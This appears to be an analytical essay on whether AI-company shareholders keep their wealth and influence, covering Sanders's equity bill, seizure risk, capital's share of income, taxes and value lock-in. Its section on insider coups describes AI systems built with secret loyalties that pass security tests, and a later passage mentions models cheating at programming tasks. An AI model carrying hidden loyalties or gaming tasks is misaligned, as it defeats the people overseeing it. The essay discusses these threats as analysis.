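Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the government to take half of every large AI company without paying for it. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, announced on June 2, 2026, would require each company to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held 50% of each class of its shares. A company with one billion shares would issue another billion. Read literally, the bill would also require Anthropic to issue a second copy of each of the two shares that control it. Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced the bill, Fortune (2026) reported.

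The bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, chips for them, large AI models or advanced robotics. An investor who had spread money between AI labs and chipmakers would therefore lose half of each holding. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI work, and the government would take shares only in the AI part, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). If a company later issued more shares, including as pay for employees, it would have to give the government an equal number.

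The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional. Sanders calls the transfer an excise tax, but challengers would presumably argue that it is a taking without compensation.

The value of the remaining half would depend on how the government used its votes. Its representatives on company boards would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even where this hurt the other owners financially, and nobody could sue them for it. The government would also have a reason to press for dividends, because the bill provides for yearly spending of about 5% of the fund's value on payments and services for the public, without requiring the fund to sell any shares. Other holders of the same stock would normally receive those dividends too, which would help a donor who otherwise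 has to sell shares to raise money.

It could take a long time, though. To provide the 5% through dividends at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, a company would have to pay out about $70 billion a year. Anthropic's total annualized revenue was about $67 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

An altruist who is right about growth would be better off after an unpaid seizure of half the company than after a purchase of all of it at the market price. The table shows what would happen to the altruist who owned one thousandth of the $1.4 trillion company, assuming that the intervention does not change the company's value and that any cash stays uninvested.

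| Intervention | Value at once | Value if the company then grows fiftyfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $1.4 billion | $70 billion |
| 5% for the state in new shares, unpaid | $1.33 billion | $66.5 billion |
| Full purchase at the market price | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 50% for the state in new shares, unpaid | $0.7 billion | $35 billion |
| Full seizure, unpaid | Nothing | Nothing |

If the US government takes all of an owner's shares, the Takings Clause entitles the owner to their value on the day of the taking. An altruist who bought the shares for what they might later be worth would do better to lose half of them without compensation and keep the rest, if the company then more than doubles in value.

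A government can take everything from shareholders through ordinary legal procedures. In 2003, Russia arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, its richest man, who had funded opposition parties. The state then issued enormous tax bills to his oil company, Yukos, and auctioned its main subsidiary to collect them. In 2014, an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded Yukos's former majority shareholders about $50 billion, but Russia had still not paid a decade later.

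Governments usually avoid expropriating shareholders partly because it frightens investors, whose money they will want later. Russia did it anyway, and a government with advanced AI might be less deterred, because it would need much less private capital if AI systems could design, build and run its next data centre. The progress that made AI shares valuable would then also remove one of the main reasons not to seize them.

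### Coups by insiders

A small group could also take control of AI from inside a company or a government. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes a state today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI systems could replace them. A head of government could fill the army and civil service with AI systems loyal to one person. The leaders of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties. These systems would pass every security test and act on their loyalties only after the military relied on them. A few officials might also keep the best AI for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks to themselves, and use it to gain enough power to make a coup easy.

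*AI 2027* warns that if a company's written rules tell its AI systems to obey the chief executive, that person could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her alone. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think this would probably be legal. They suggest training AI systems to refuse any secret change to their successors' goals, and letting people use the most dangerous capabilities only while many others watch.

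The plotters would not need the company's shareholders, but they might keep stock markets and money going anyway. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the scenario, argued for this in an online discussion. He assumed that AI systems will keep following a written specification. In his view, nobody could simply add an instruction to help the chief executive seize power, because the safety team, the shareholders and the government would all object. A chief executive who tried would also risk prison, when they could become a trillionaire legally instead. Alexander expected the specification to keep telling AI systems to serve users, obey the law and defer to some sort of board, which would later include government officials.

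If so, the new order would grow out of the old one. The people in charge would be rich and would have good reasons to keep a system in which money counts. They would also be very busy, and replacing the whole economic order takes time.

One critic replied that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people to key posts, and that a chief executive may already have more control over appointments than Stalin did. The critic added that being a trillionaire would be a poor substitute for ruling everything. Alexander answered that safety researchers at OpenAI had repeatedly criticised their leadership, resigned and founded competitors. A plotter would have to replace such people with loyal and extremely competent ones, then change every important model over several months without anyone telling the government. The plot would work only if the company were far ahead of every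 rival.

Another participant suggested doing it in small steps that each looked harmless. The company could define the specification as the latest version signed with a particular digital key, and the chief executive could keep a copy of the key and wait for the right time to use it. Someone else asked whether the company as a whole might turn its AI against everyone outside it, which would not require deceiving colleagues.

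Alexander's argument about a lone chief executive is the stronger one, at least while humans still do much of the work of training AI systems and can notice what is happening. The objection about a whole company is harder to answer, because the colleagues who might have raised the alarm would then share in the gains. Neither side can point to a similar case.

Alexander argued that a plotter would need part of the existing elite, including business leaders who might be among the largest shareholders. Even if he is right, this is limited reassurance for outside shareholders. Those leaders would want to keep their own wealth, but they would have no need to protect a pension fund or a charity with 0.1% of the stock. One participant thought it unlikely but not ridiculous that plotters would divide the gains according to shareholdings, because the share register would give them a ready-made division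 they could all accept. The reply was that people who had just conspired to take over the world would more naturally split the gains equally, especially since many of the biggest shareholders would be outside the conspiracy.

### Trillionaires who do not rule

*AI 2027* has a slowdown ending in which the president merges the AI projects. In it, the AI company OpenBrain discovers that its best system is working against it. A joint committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain goes back to weaker systems whose reasoning humans can read. The committee grows to include five to ten technology executives and a similar number of officials, including the president. All of them must approve any change to the AI's specification, and each can read the others' conversations with it, so nobody can use it to plot against the rest.

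By April 2028 they have an AI system far more capable than any human. The United States and China sign a treaty, the vice president wins the election, and by 2029 the stock market is soaring. People who made the right AI investments become billionaires, and billionaires become trillionaires. Everyone else has enough to live on, but Manhattan penthouses are still scarce and go to the very rich. Even the richest tycoons, though, rank below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs".

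Alexander quoted this passage to show that wealth could outlast the change. One of his critics had read the same ending as showing a new ruling class, the committee, replacing the shareholders as industrialists once replaced landed aristocrats. Both readings fit the text, because the shareholders keep their money but lose whatever power came with it.

Shareholders may not keep even their money for long. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect almost all government revenue to come from taxing AI companies, "or perhaps nationalizing" them. They also think the committee cannot share power with a democracy indefinitely, so it will either give up its control of the AI, perhaps to Congress first, or use that control to end democracy, in which case its rule might become permanent.

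The ending is weak evidence that shareholders would do well. It covers the stock market in only a few sentences and rests on what its authors call optimistic assumptions about making AI safe. Alexander's defence of it is not independent support, since he helped write it. The ending is useful for showing that shareholders' claims could remain intact and enormously valuable under rulers who had no need to listen to shareholders.

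### What a rich altruist could do under such rulers

Suppose an altruist's shares have grown to $10 billion in this world. How much that money could do would depend heavily on the cause. The committee would have little reason to stop the altruist from paying for medical research or protecting a rainforest. But it could have the money frozen if the altruist tried to campaign for Congress to take control of the AI, and the government's AI surveillance system would make the campaign hard to hide. Khodorkovsky's fortune did not protect him after he spent some of it on politics.

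Rich people influence governments today partly because politicians need campaign funds and need companies to invest and hire. The committee members would need much less from rich people because they would have superhuman political advice, a growing robot army and tax revenue from the AI companies.

The altruist would also have little chance to influence elections. In the story, the committee gives both main parties equal access to its AI's campaign advice. An altruist who backed a third candidate would have to pay for weaker advice or ask the committee for access. Buying research would be awkward too, because the public version of the AI is instructed to improve public sentiment around AI, which makes it a poor choice for an independent study of the risks.

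Money might still be useful if the committee were divided. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think that members who favoured democracy might alert the press or Congress, and that Congress could then have real influence because the AI systems would not all be working for one side. A donor could pay for lawyers, journalists, and the living costs of officials who had lost their jobs by speaking out. But the authors expect the main power struggle to have played out in 2028, and in their story the stock market doesn't make investors trillionaires until 2029.

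## Do shareholders gain most if many AI companies and countries grow peacefully?

If nobody seizes control of advanced AI, shareholders keep their shares and own part of a much richer economy. There is a serious economic argument that owners of capital would then receive almost all of the world's income. But capital includes power stations, warehouses and robot factories as well as AI companies, and AI companies might not keep much of the gain.

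### Why owners might collect almost all income

The best-known version of the argument is in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, and Dwarkesh Patel, who also wrote *Classical Liberal AGI*. *Capital in the 22nd Century* starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that, because rich people save more and earn higher returns, wealth keeps concentrating until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it.

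Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because workers and equipment have complemented each other. For example, a worker with two hammers gains little from a third. As owners accumulated equipment, each extra piece earned less, while workers became more productive and earned more. Owners' share of income in rich countries has therefore stayed between about 20% and 40%.

Economists measure how easily firms can replace workers with equipment by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is about 2. In the standard model,

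capital income ÷ labour income = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour and c is a constant. Suppose owners receive 40% of income, and capital per worker then grows a hundredfold with no change in technology. If σ is 0.5, the owners' share falls below 1%. If σ is 2, it rises to about 87%. Most estimates for the past put σ below 1, and Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 of them. The owners' share has not collapsed, because new technology kept letting each worker make use of more equipment.

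Trammell and Patel expect AI and robots to push σ above 1, because robots can use tools in place of people. Extra robots would stay useful as they multiplied, and their owners' share of income would approach 100%. People without savings can catch up today by working, but after full automation almost all income would come from investments. Wealth would then depend on how much people owned at the start, how much they saved and what returns they earned. The wealthiest 1% of Americans already own 54% of the public stock that American households hold, and the poorer half own 1%.

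Small differences in saving would add up quickly. Suppose two foundations have equal endowments and both earn 30% a year. One reinvests everything, and the other spends 5% of its endowment at the end of each year, the minimum for American foundations. After 20 years, the first endowment has grown 190-fold and the second 68-fold, which leaves the second with only 36% as much as the first. Trammell and Patel expect foundations and charitable trusts that spend slowly to receive a growing share of the world's income.

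They also advise anyone who wants their favoured causes to own a noticeable share of the future to accumulate capital early, get into private companies with valuable AI technology, and take unusual risks. "You will probably go bust," they write, but they see no other way to catch up with the very rich. Someone who cares about the size of a future budget rather than its share of the total has much less reason to gamble.

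Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in *Machine intelligence and capital* in 2014. He asked why someone with 1% of the world's resources could not reinvest and keep 1% forever. In the past, most income went to workers, so a person with 1% of the capital received only about 0.3% of world output. Governments also taxed or confiscated large fortunes. Owners died, and their heirs and managers had different goals.

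AI could weaken each of these limits. Owners of AI systems would collect what workers now earn, and they could appoint an AI manager that shared their values and never died. His answer on confiscation depends on a bigger assumption, that AI systems will win political representation and some will defend the owner's values. He called the overall conclusion plausible but very far from certain.

### What the argument takes for granted

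Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the arithmetic in *Capital in the 22nd Century* but not the scenario it describes. In *Dos Capital*, he points out that Trammell and Patel implicitly assume that humans remain the main owners and that everyone respects private property at any scale, even ownership of whole galaxies. Patel made the second assumption explicit in *Classical Liberal AGI*, where he wrote that shares would be worthless if AI systems left the legal system.

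Property rights could also change without a takeover or a coup. Mowshowitz quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who expects people's shared understanding of property rights to shift considerably if AI brings such abundance. Voters who accept that someone can own a house might still find it absurd for someone to own a galaxy.

In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that capital's share of income could plausibly rise, but would reach 100% only under very special conditions. Investors keep adding machines only while the next one earns enough to cover its loss of value and the return savers want for waiting. An AI chip might lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because better chips appear, and savers might want another 3%. For accumulation to continue forever, each new chip would have to earn 33% a year, however many chips already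 exist. If returns ever fall below that level, accumulation stops and workers keep some of the income.

Mowshowitz replies that it makes little sense to ask how easily capital can replace labour in a world where it already has. That is fair if capital has already replaced labour, but Albrecht is asking whether that would ever happen. The disagreement matters much less to shareholders than to workers. If owners now receive 40% of income, a rise to 70% multiplies their income by 1.75 and a rise to 100% multiplies it by 2.5, for an economy of the same size. Both effects are small compared with fiftyfold economic growth. Obsolescence could hurt shareholders more, because a company whose chips lose 30% of their value every year has to spend heavily before it can pay shareholders anything.

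In a 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell discussed another way for workers to keep a large share of income. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, suggested that people may keep paying for human involvement, such as a doctor who delivers a diagnosis and offers support. In one of his experiments, people valued a unique art print much more when a person had made it than when an AI had. If people quickly had enough of everything that machines can make, they would spend most of their money on one another's work.

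Trammell doubts that they would have enough. He imagines a medieval Mongolian who expects automation to satisfy everyone's demand for horses, yogurt and yurts, and concludes that people will spend the rest of their money on singers. But people invented new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. His central prediction is that the same will happen with AI, though he says it could go either way.

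### Higher dividends and lower share prices

Shareholders could earn more from their companies and still see their shares fall in price. Trammell and Patel mention this possibility in passing. In a simple model, the price of a share is

P = D ÷ (r − g)

where D is next year's dividend, r is the yearly return investors demand and g is the yearly growth of dividends. With a dividend of $2, a required return of 6% and growth of 2%, the share costs $50. Now let AI double the dividend to $4 and raise its growth to 10%, but let investors demand 20%, because new data centres and factories offer that much. The price falls to $40.

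A donor who lives on dividends has twice the income, but one who has to sell gets a fifth less than before, although the money can now earn 20% a year elsewhere. Anthropic's shareholders would have to sell to get money from their shares for as long as the company pays no dividend. If growth rose to 18%, the price would be $200, so whether a company's share price rises or falls depends on whether its profits grow fast enough to keep up with what investors can earn elsewhere.

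### Who earns the profits from AI

Christiano's investor owns 1% of everything, so if a new company takes customers from an old one, the investor loses on one holding and gains on the other. Someone who holds only AI companies has no such protection. They might also miss most of the profits from AI, since Trammell and Patel note that the developers of a new technology have usually kept only a minority of the profits it made possible. Most of the growth from railways went to people who bought and sold the goods the trains carried. Still, developers tend to receive more than the average firm.

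Imas compares AI with electricity and social media, which are both used almost everywhere. Most of the benefit of electricity went to the businesses and people who use it, and electricity companies have little power over them. Social media platforms, however, kept the profits from their technology. If AI resembles electricity, a fund that owns shares in the whole economy will capture the gains, because all the companies in it will use AI. An investor who holds only AI companies could miss most of those gains.

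Nvidia, a chip maker, currently earns far more than any AI lab. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) puts its net income at $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. This profit was almost four times Anthropic's revenue for its third quarter. Nvidia also paid out $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, so they can already draw money from AI. But margins this high give every large customer a reason to design its own chips, and they don't guarantee what Nvidia will earn after a transition.

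Energy suppliers and landowners could gain if their resources became the main limit on growth. But Trammell and Patel estimate that only about 5% of world income now goes to natural resources. They expect that share to approach 100% only once solar panels and robot factories have filled most of the available space, which may take a long time. Ordinary houses look like a poor substitute for AI equity, because much of their value comes from an ageing building or from being near other people, and neither is useful for a data centre.

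The eventual winners may be companies that don't exist yet. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares the transition with the Industrial Revolution, when factory owners started from a much smaller base and soon became richer than the landowners. Investors in today's AI labs could end up like the landowners, though they like to think of themselves as the factory owners. In the interview, Patel worried that Anthropic's value might fall to zero while some unknown robotics company took over the market.

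New companies do much of their growing while private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell pointed out in the interview that anyone who buys an index fund can still own most of the market, and he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long. Anthropic has since gone public, but most people still can't buy shares in a private company that might one day displace it.

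### How close the leading models are

AI labs competed intensely in late 2026. On October 27, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 50. Three weeks later, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 but came third, behind newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

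Google had been far behind earlier in the year. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the company released no new model above its cheaper Flash range for more than seven months. On the previous version of the index, its old model scored 30, and Argon then tied GPT-6 Astra at 53. Google offered Argon at half price at launch.

The price gaps are wider than the quality gaps. On Artificial Analysis's coding tests, Neon scored 59, and Claude Opus 5.5 and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 both scored 58. The average task cost $6.86 with Neon, $12.61 with Opus and $15.47 with Fable. By November, OpenAI had also undercut its own GPT-6 Astra, which had been one point behind the leading model in October. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2 Sol, matched Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

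Lower prices may not mean lower profits, since a lab may have cut its own costs just as fast or may sell far more at the lower price. There is also evidence that a lead has some value. When Artificial Analysis introduced its new index, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, widened from 3 points to 12. Part of this must come from the change of tests, since more of them are now private and so harder to prepare for. But the wider gap suggests that open-weight models had been further behind than they appeared.

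Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first and called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive. They think Fable's price is already too high for many tasks. A trading firm might pay several times as much for a slightly better answer, but a company sorting invoices would not. If so, the leading lab could charge high prices for a limited range of work and would have to compete on price for the rest.

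Imas thinks that how much shareholders gain may depend on open models. If these stay six to nine months behind the leading labs' models, everyone will have access to AGI within a year of the first lab building it. The labs could still earn a great deal in those months, especially if AI speeds up research, but they would have to stay ahead to keep earning it.

### The price of winning

One dominant AI company would be worth the most to its owners, because it could charge what it liked and no rival could match its next model. It would also be the obvious company for a government to take over. Patel made this point in the interview, citing a threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. He thought such a threat would be much harder to make if no lab were clearly ahead, and he hoped competition would make AI models a commodity.

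In a hypothetical example, an investor puts equal amounts of money into five labs. If one lab's shares rise a hundredfold and the other four labs' shares become worthless, the portfolio is worth 20 times what it cost. But if there is a 70% chance that the government takes the winning lab without payment, the portfolio's expected value is only 6 times the cost. If instead all five labs survive and their shares rise tenfold, with a 10% chance that the government takes them all without payment, the expected value is 9 times the cost.

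The industry is worth twice as much in the first case, but the investor is still worse off. Someone who had invested only in the winner would have an expected 30 times their money in that case, though they would most likely end up with nothing. Peaceful competition is therefore better for an investor who cannot tell which lab will win, as long as it leaves the labs some profit. If the same five labs competed so hard that their shares only doubled, a dominant company would be the better investment, even though the government would probably seize it.

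Trammell raised a drawback of competition that matters especially to altruists. A lab with a comfortable lead can slow down to make its systems safer, which a lab with five close rivals probably can't do. A donor who holds AI equity to pay for safety work might therefore find that the conditions that make seizure of the shares least likely also make the world more dangerous. Trammell suggested that a leading lab could keep its lead while the public owned it widely. That might also protect the shares, since voters would have less reason to support a seizure that cost them money. But half of American households together own only about 1% of public stock, so most voters would have very little to lose.

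### How shareholders lose money slowly

Ordinary business decisions can shrink a shareholder's claim without any seizure. The simplest is a sale of new shares. If a company worth $1 trillion with one billion shares sells 100 million new ones at $1,000 each, it gains $100 billion in cash. Existing holders then own a smaller fraction of the company, but each share is still worth $1,000 because the company is now worth $1.1 trillion.

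If the company is short of money and has to sell the same shares at $500, each share is then worth about $955. If it gives them to employees, each is worth about $909 plus whatever the employees' work adds. Issuing shares like this once does little harm, but AI companies need enormous sums for computing power and may have to raise money many times. Anthropic's computing commitments make this a concern if its revenue disappoints. Nvidia is currently doing the reverse by buying back its own stock, which gives each remaining share a larger claim on the company.

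Fraud is harder to measure. Trammell and Patel explain that when much of a company's value lies in secret technology, outsiders struggle to judge what it is worth, and publishing the details would destroy some of that value. This is their explanation for why more companies stay private, but the same secrecy would help dishonest insiders. The managers of a public AI company could license its best model cheaply to a private firm that they owned, then tell shareholders that the model had fallen short of expectations. A court could reverse the deal if somebody discovered it, but shareholders with almost no votes would have little power to demand an investigation.

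Taxes could take much more than either. After 50 years, a 2% yearly tax on wealth would leave an investor with 36% of what they would otherwise have had. Patel worries that even a 0.5% tax would rise, as income tax did after starting low. He and Trammell nonetheless recommend a high and progressive tax on capital in their essay, because they see almost no other way to stop inequality from growing without limit.

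They doubt that one country could impose it alone. In their example, an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and when one raises its tax, the investor puts all new money in the other. At a return of 5%, the other country has twice as much of the capital after around a decade, but at 100% this takes a year. Robot factories also don't need a local workforce, so they can be built almost anywhere. Mowshowitz sees this as less of an obstacle. He points out that governments can stop capital from leaving and that powerful countries can impose their will on weaker ones.

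Albrecht argues that workers would end up paying a capital tax, even a global one. Savers who want a certain return after tax will invest less until returns rise to compensate them, and workers with less equipment earn lower wages. This argument applies to the long run and to capital not yet built. But people who already own shares when a government announces an unexpected tax can't undo their investment, and the share price will probably fall at once.

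How much tax shareholders pay would depend on what voters wanted. If output per person grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would give everyone today's average income. Mowshowitz expects that a very small tax would keep everyone alive and comfortable. Stopping some people from becoming a million times richer than others would require far higher taxes, and he expects voters to demand massive redistribution if they still have the power to get it.

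### Which kinds of redistribution leave shares alone

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) arranges the main proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens. It deliberately leaves out how a government would raise the money, but that largely determines what happens to existing shareholders.

| Scheme | What citizens receive | Likely effect on existing shares |
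| --- | --- | --- |
| Philanthropic giving | Whatever the owners choose to give | None |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | Owners keep their shares but may pay higher taxes |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from capital that the state owns | Small if the state buys shares, large if it takes them |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, perhaps with limits on selling | Small if the state buys shares, large if it takes them |
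| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Equipment of their own that they can shut down or destroy | Depends on who pays for the equipment, and on whether citizens use the switches |

If a state bought shares at the market price, it could make existing holders richer, because its purchases would push the price up. Trammell told Patel that the right approach was probably to raise a broad tax, buy shares in companies such as Anthropic and give them to everyone. He hoped that no populist proposal would instead expropriate a company that everyone happened to have heard of. Senator Sanders's bill, which would take half of every large AI company in new shares, comes close to what he feared. Trammell and Ho use the term "sovereign wealth fund" broadly enough to cover both the fund this bill would create and one that paid for every share.

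An investor can therefore learn little about the risk from a scheme's name alone. A government might pay for a universal basic income with a heavy tax on AI companies' profits, even though the scheme sounds harmless to shareholders because nobody takes their stock. It could pay for universal basic capital, which sounds more threatening, with a consumption tax that leaves those profits largely untouched.

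Even a state fund that paid for its shares could vote for policies that reduce the other owners' profits, as the fund in Sanders's bill could. Millions of small owners would be less likely to agree on such policies.

Trammell and Ho include the kill switches mainly to show how far the idea of control could go, and they acknowledge the immense risks of fitting critical infrastructure with ways to destroy it. The switches would give citizens something like workers' current power to strike. An outside investor would presumably pay less for shares in a company whose data centres depended on infrastructure fitted with these switches, since any of a great many strangers could shut part of it off.

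## Could shareholders influence values and institutions that are settled early and for good?

Voters can repeal a wealth tax they regret, and a later government can undo almost any scheme for sharing out capital, but value lock-in would make some decisions permanent. Shareholders' influence over those decisions would depend on how much power their shares gave them when the decisions were locked in.

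### How a society could stop changing

Regimes have usually changed because their leaders died, their successors wanted something else, their own soldiers turned on them or foreigners invaded. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI could remove all of these causes. An institution run by AI systems could then pursue one set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The paper mainly argues that this would be technically possible, and says little about how likely it is.

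The institution would first have to record its values. An AI system that had discussed thousands of hard cases with a constitution's authors could answer questions they never thought of, which the written text could not. Keeping several copies of the system would also make the record very durable. If each copy independently had a 1% chance of giving a corrupted answer, the majority answer would be wrong about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% with five. Storing the copies on several continents would protect them against local disasters.

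AI systems that learn from experience might still drift away from the original values. For important decisions, the institution could start a fresh copy that hadn't drifted. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The paper was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Police and military AI systems loyal to the same values would stop anyone from building a rival institution.

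Permanent lock-in is easiest to imagine under a single dominant power, but MacAskill thinks rival countries could also bind themselves with a treaty that AI systems on both sides enforce. Lock-in might also happen without anyone planning it. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely.

Finnveden and his co-authors are less sure about preventing drift than about storing values. They know of no credible reason why an institution couldn't prevent drift completely, but they can't rule out every source of it. Longer lives alone might do little to prevent it. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would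 face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That is a fair objection to the word "forever", but a billion years is so long that it makes little difference to shareholders.

A group could also start with much less control than this. Leaders who can secure their power for 10 years might use that time to secure it for another 20, and then for another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks a group could probably achieve it already. So the outcome could be settled years before anyone has the technology to make a regime permanent.

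### Four ways to divide influence

Suppose a charitable fund with no board seat owns 0.1% of an AI company, and the company accounts for a fifth of the world's wealth. The world then permanently divides 8 billion galaxies, about as many as there are people alive. These invented figures show how much depends on the rule used to divide the galaxies.

| Rule for dividing influence | What the fund would have |
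| --- | --- |
| Wealth | 0.02% of the total, or 1.6 million galaxies |
| Votes | No vote of its own, only those of the people who run it |
| Control of the AI systems | Whatever the people in control chose to give it |
| Judgement of an aligned AI | Whatever the AI considered right, which might have nothing to do with shares |

MacAskill describes a scenario in which star systems are auctioned, and whoever is richest at the time could buy the most and might lock in their economic power. Before the auction, the fund would have to exchange its shares for something the auctioneer accepted. If star systems instead went to whoever arrived first, the company might claim some, but the fund would depend on the board to give it its 0.1%.

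An auction might also come too late. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that wealth on Earth is mainly useful for winning an earlier contest to build a Dyson swarm, a vast fleet of solar collectors around the sun. Its owner would be more powerful than Earth's entire economy.

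If people settled the matter by voting, the fund could pay for campaigns to persuade them, for as long as the law allowed. Voters might also decide to hand out claims to space widely and let people sell them. Something like this happens in the epilogue of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the *AI 2027* team. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents the scenario as a wish list rather than a prediction. If people sold their galaxies for $1 million each, a fund with $10 billion could buy 10,000.

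*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* objects that wealth from before AGI would then turn into permanent ownership of space. The post compares the epilogue with Russian privatisation after the Soviet collapse, when ordinary people received shares in state companies, most sold them cheaply, and a few owners took control. Among other remedies, it proposes banning the sale of claims to space, as laws already ban the sale of organs. That might protect the public, but it would also prevent the fund from buying galaxies.

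If influence went to whoever controlled the AI systems, owning shares might not matter either. Shareholders don't vote on an AI system's values. Executives and engineers write the specification that they train a model to follow. Shareholders can at most elect the directors who oversee those executives and engineers, and holders of Anthropic's Class A shares have little power to do even that.

One critic of the talk about owning galaxies said it takes for granted that developers will build AI to do what its owners want and will count every shareholder as an owner. The critic expected most shareholders to have no direct way to influence AI systems' values while capabilities were rising fast. A participant in Alexander's online discussion defended the idea that a board might divide the gains by shareholding, but gave it a probability of only around 1–2%.

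### Would an aligned AI keep the distribution of wealth it found?

An AI that cared about everyone would have no obvious reason to give the fund 1.6 million galaxies. The size of the fund's holding depends on which stocks it picked, when it bought them and when AGI arrived. The AI could not tell from any of this who needs the resources or who would use them well. The essay that Alexander was answering in that discussion made this argument, and added that people who had sped up AI could just as easily end up with nothing.

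This is a good argument against expecting galaxies as a reward for buying shares, but a weaker one for expecting shareholders to lose everything. An AI that cared about humanity's interests might also care about keeping promises, or might expect people to fight back if it cancelled everyone's savings, so it might honour claims up to some generous limit. An altruist might not mind losing anything above that limit, since such an AI would probably support many of the fund's projects anyway.

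Alexander replied that this kind of AI is possible but very hard to build, and that companies are not trying to and have no reason to start. They train models to follow a specification, much as a good remote worker follows instructions, and he expects there will be little time to change that approach before superintelligence arrives. An AI that served its users and obeyed national law would not redistribute wealth on its own. Policymakers would ask it how to get safely into the far future while the existing economy carried on.

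Critics doubted that the training would work reliably, and pointed to models that cheat at programming tasks. Alexander agreed that no current method works in every situation. But he said that if humanity survives, somebody will have found one that does, and he saw no reason to think this approach was less likely to succeed than any other.

Even if it does succeed, an AI that obeys national law protects shareholders only as far as the law does. If Congress passed Senator Sanders's bill, the same AI would help issue the new shares to the Treasury. One critic also pointed out that under OpenAI's specification, models should not act as enforcers of the law, so an AI that never stole shares might do nothing to stop a person who did. And if policymakers asked a superintelligent adviser how to arrange the far future, it might answer that existing fortunes were a poor basis for doing so. On Alexander's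 assumptions, shares could easily last until the settlement but matter little in it.

### Bostrom's plan to make shares count

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a way for shareholders to have more influence. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people, charities and governments around the world would buy shares in them. Bostrom describes this as basically a more complete form of the status quo, and says he doesn't have very high conviction in the proposal.

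In his example, anyone can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. Class B shares have ten votes and Class C shares have 1,000, and only citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI might be able to buy them. Founders could also receive Class C shares. A single foreign country and its citizens could own at most perhaps 20% of the company. Ideally, charities that aim to benefit all of humanity would hold a significant portion.

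Bostrom also wants to make the company hard to seize. The US government would promise, preferably in laws and treaties, not to nationalise it or tax it punitively. The company would spread its data centres over several countries, and a group of foreign governments might hold keys that let them jointly shut down the American ones. He hopes powerful people who own the shares will oppose a seizure because it would cost them money.

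Bostrom argues that this would be less unequal than nationalisation. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Bostrom puts it at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stock ownership. It would be about 0.96 if every American had an equal stake in a nationalised project and nobody else had any, because Americans are only 4.2% of the world's population.

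The comparison is too favorable to Bostrom's model. It uses the ownership of all stocks, but founders, employees and early investors hold a large part of some AI companies. It also treats money and votes as if people held them in the same proportions. In a company with a billion Class A shares and 10 million Class C shares, the Class C holders would own 1% of the stock and cast 91% of the votes. Bostrom says that both profits and votes should ideally be spread widely, but his share classes would allow them to be concentrated, and Anthropic's founders already have a similar advantage.

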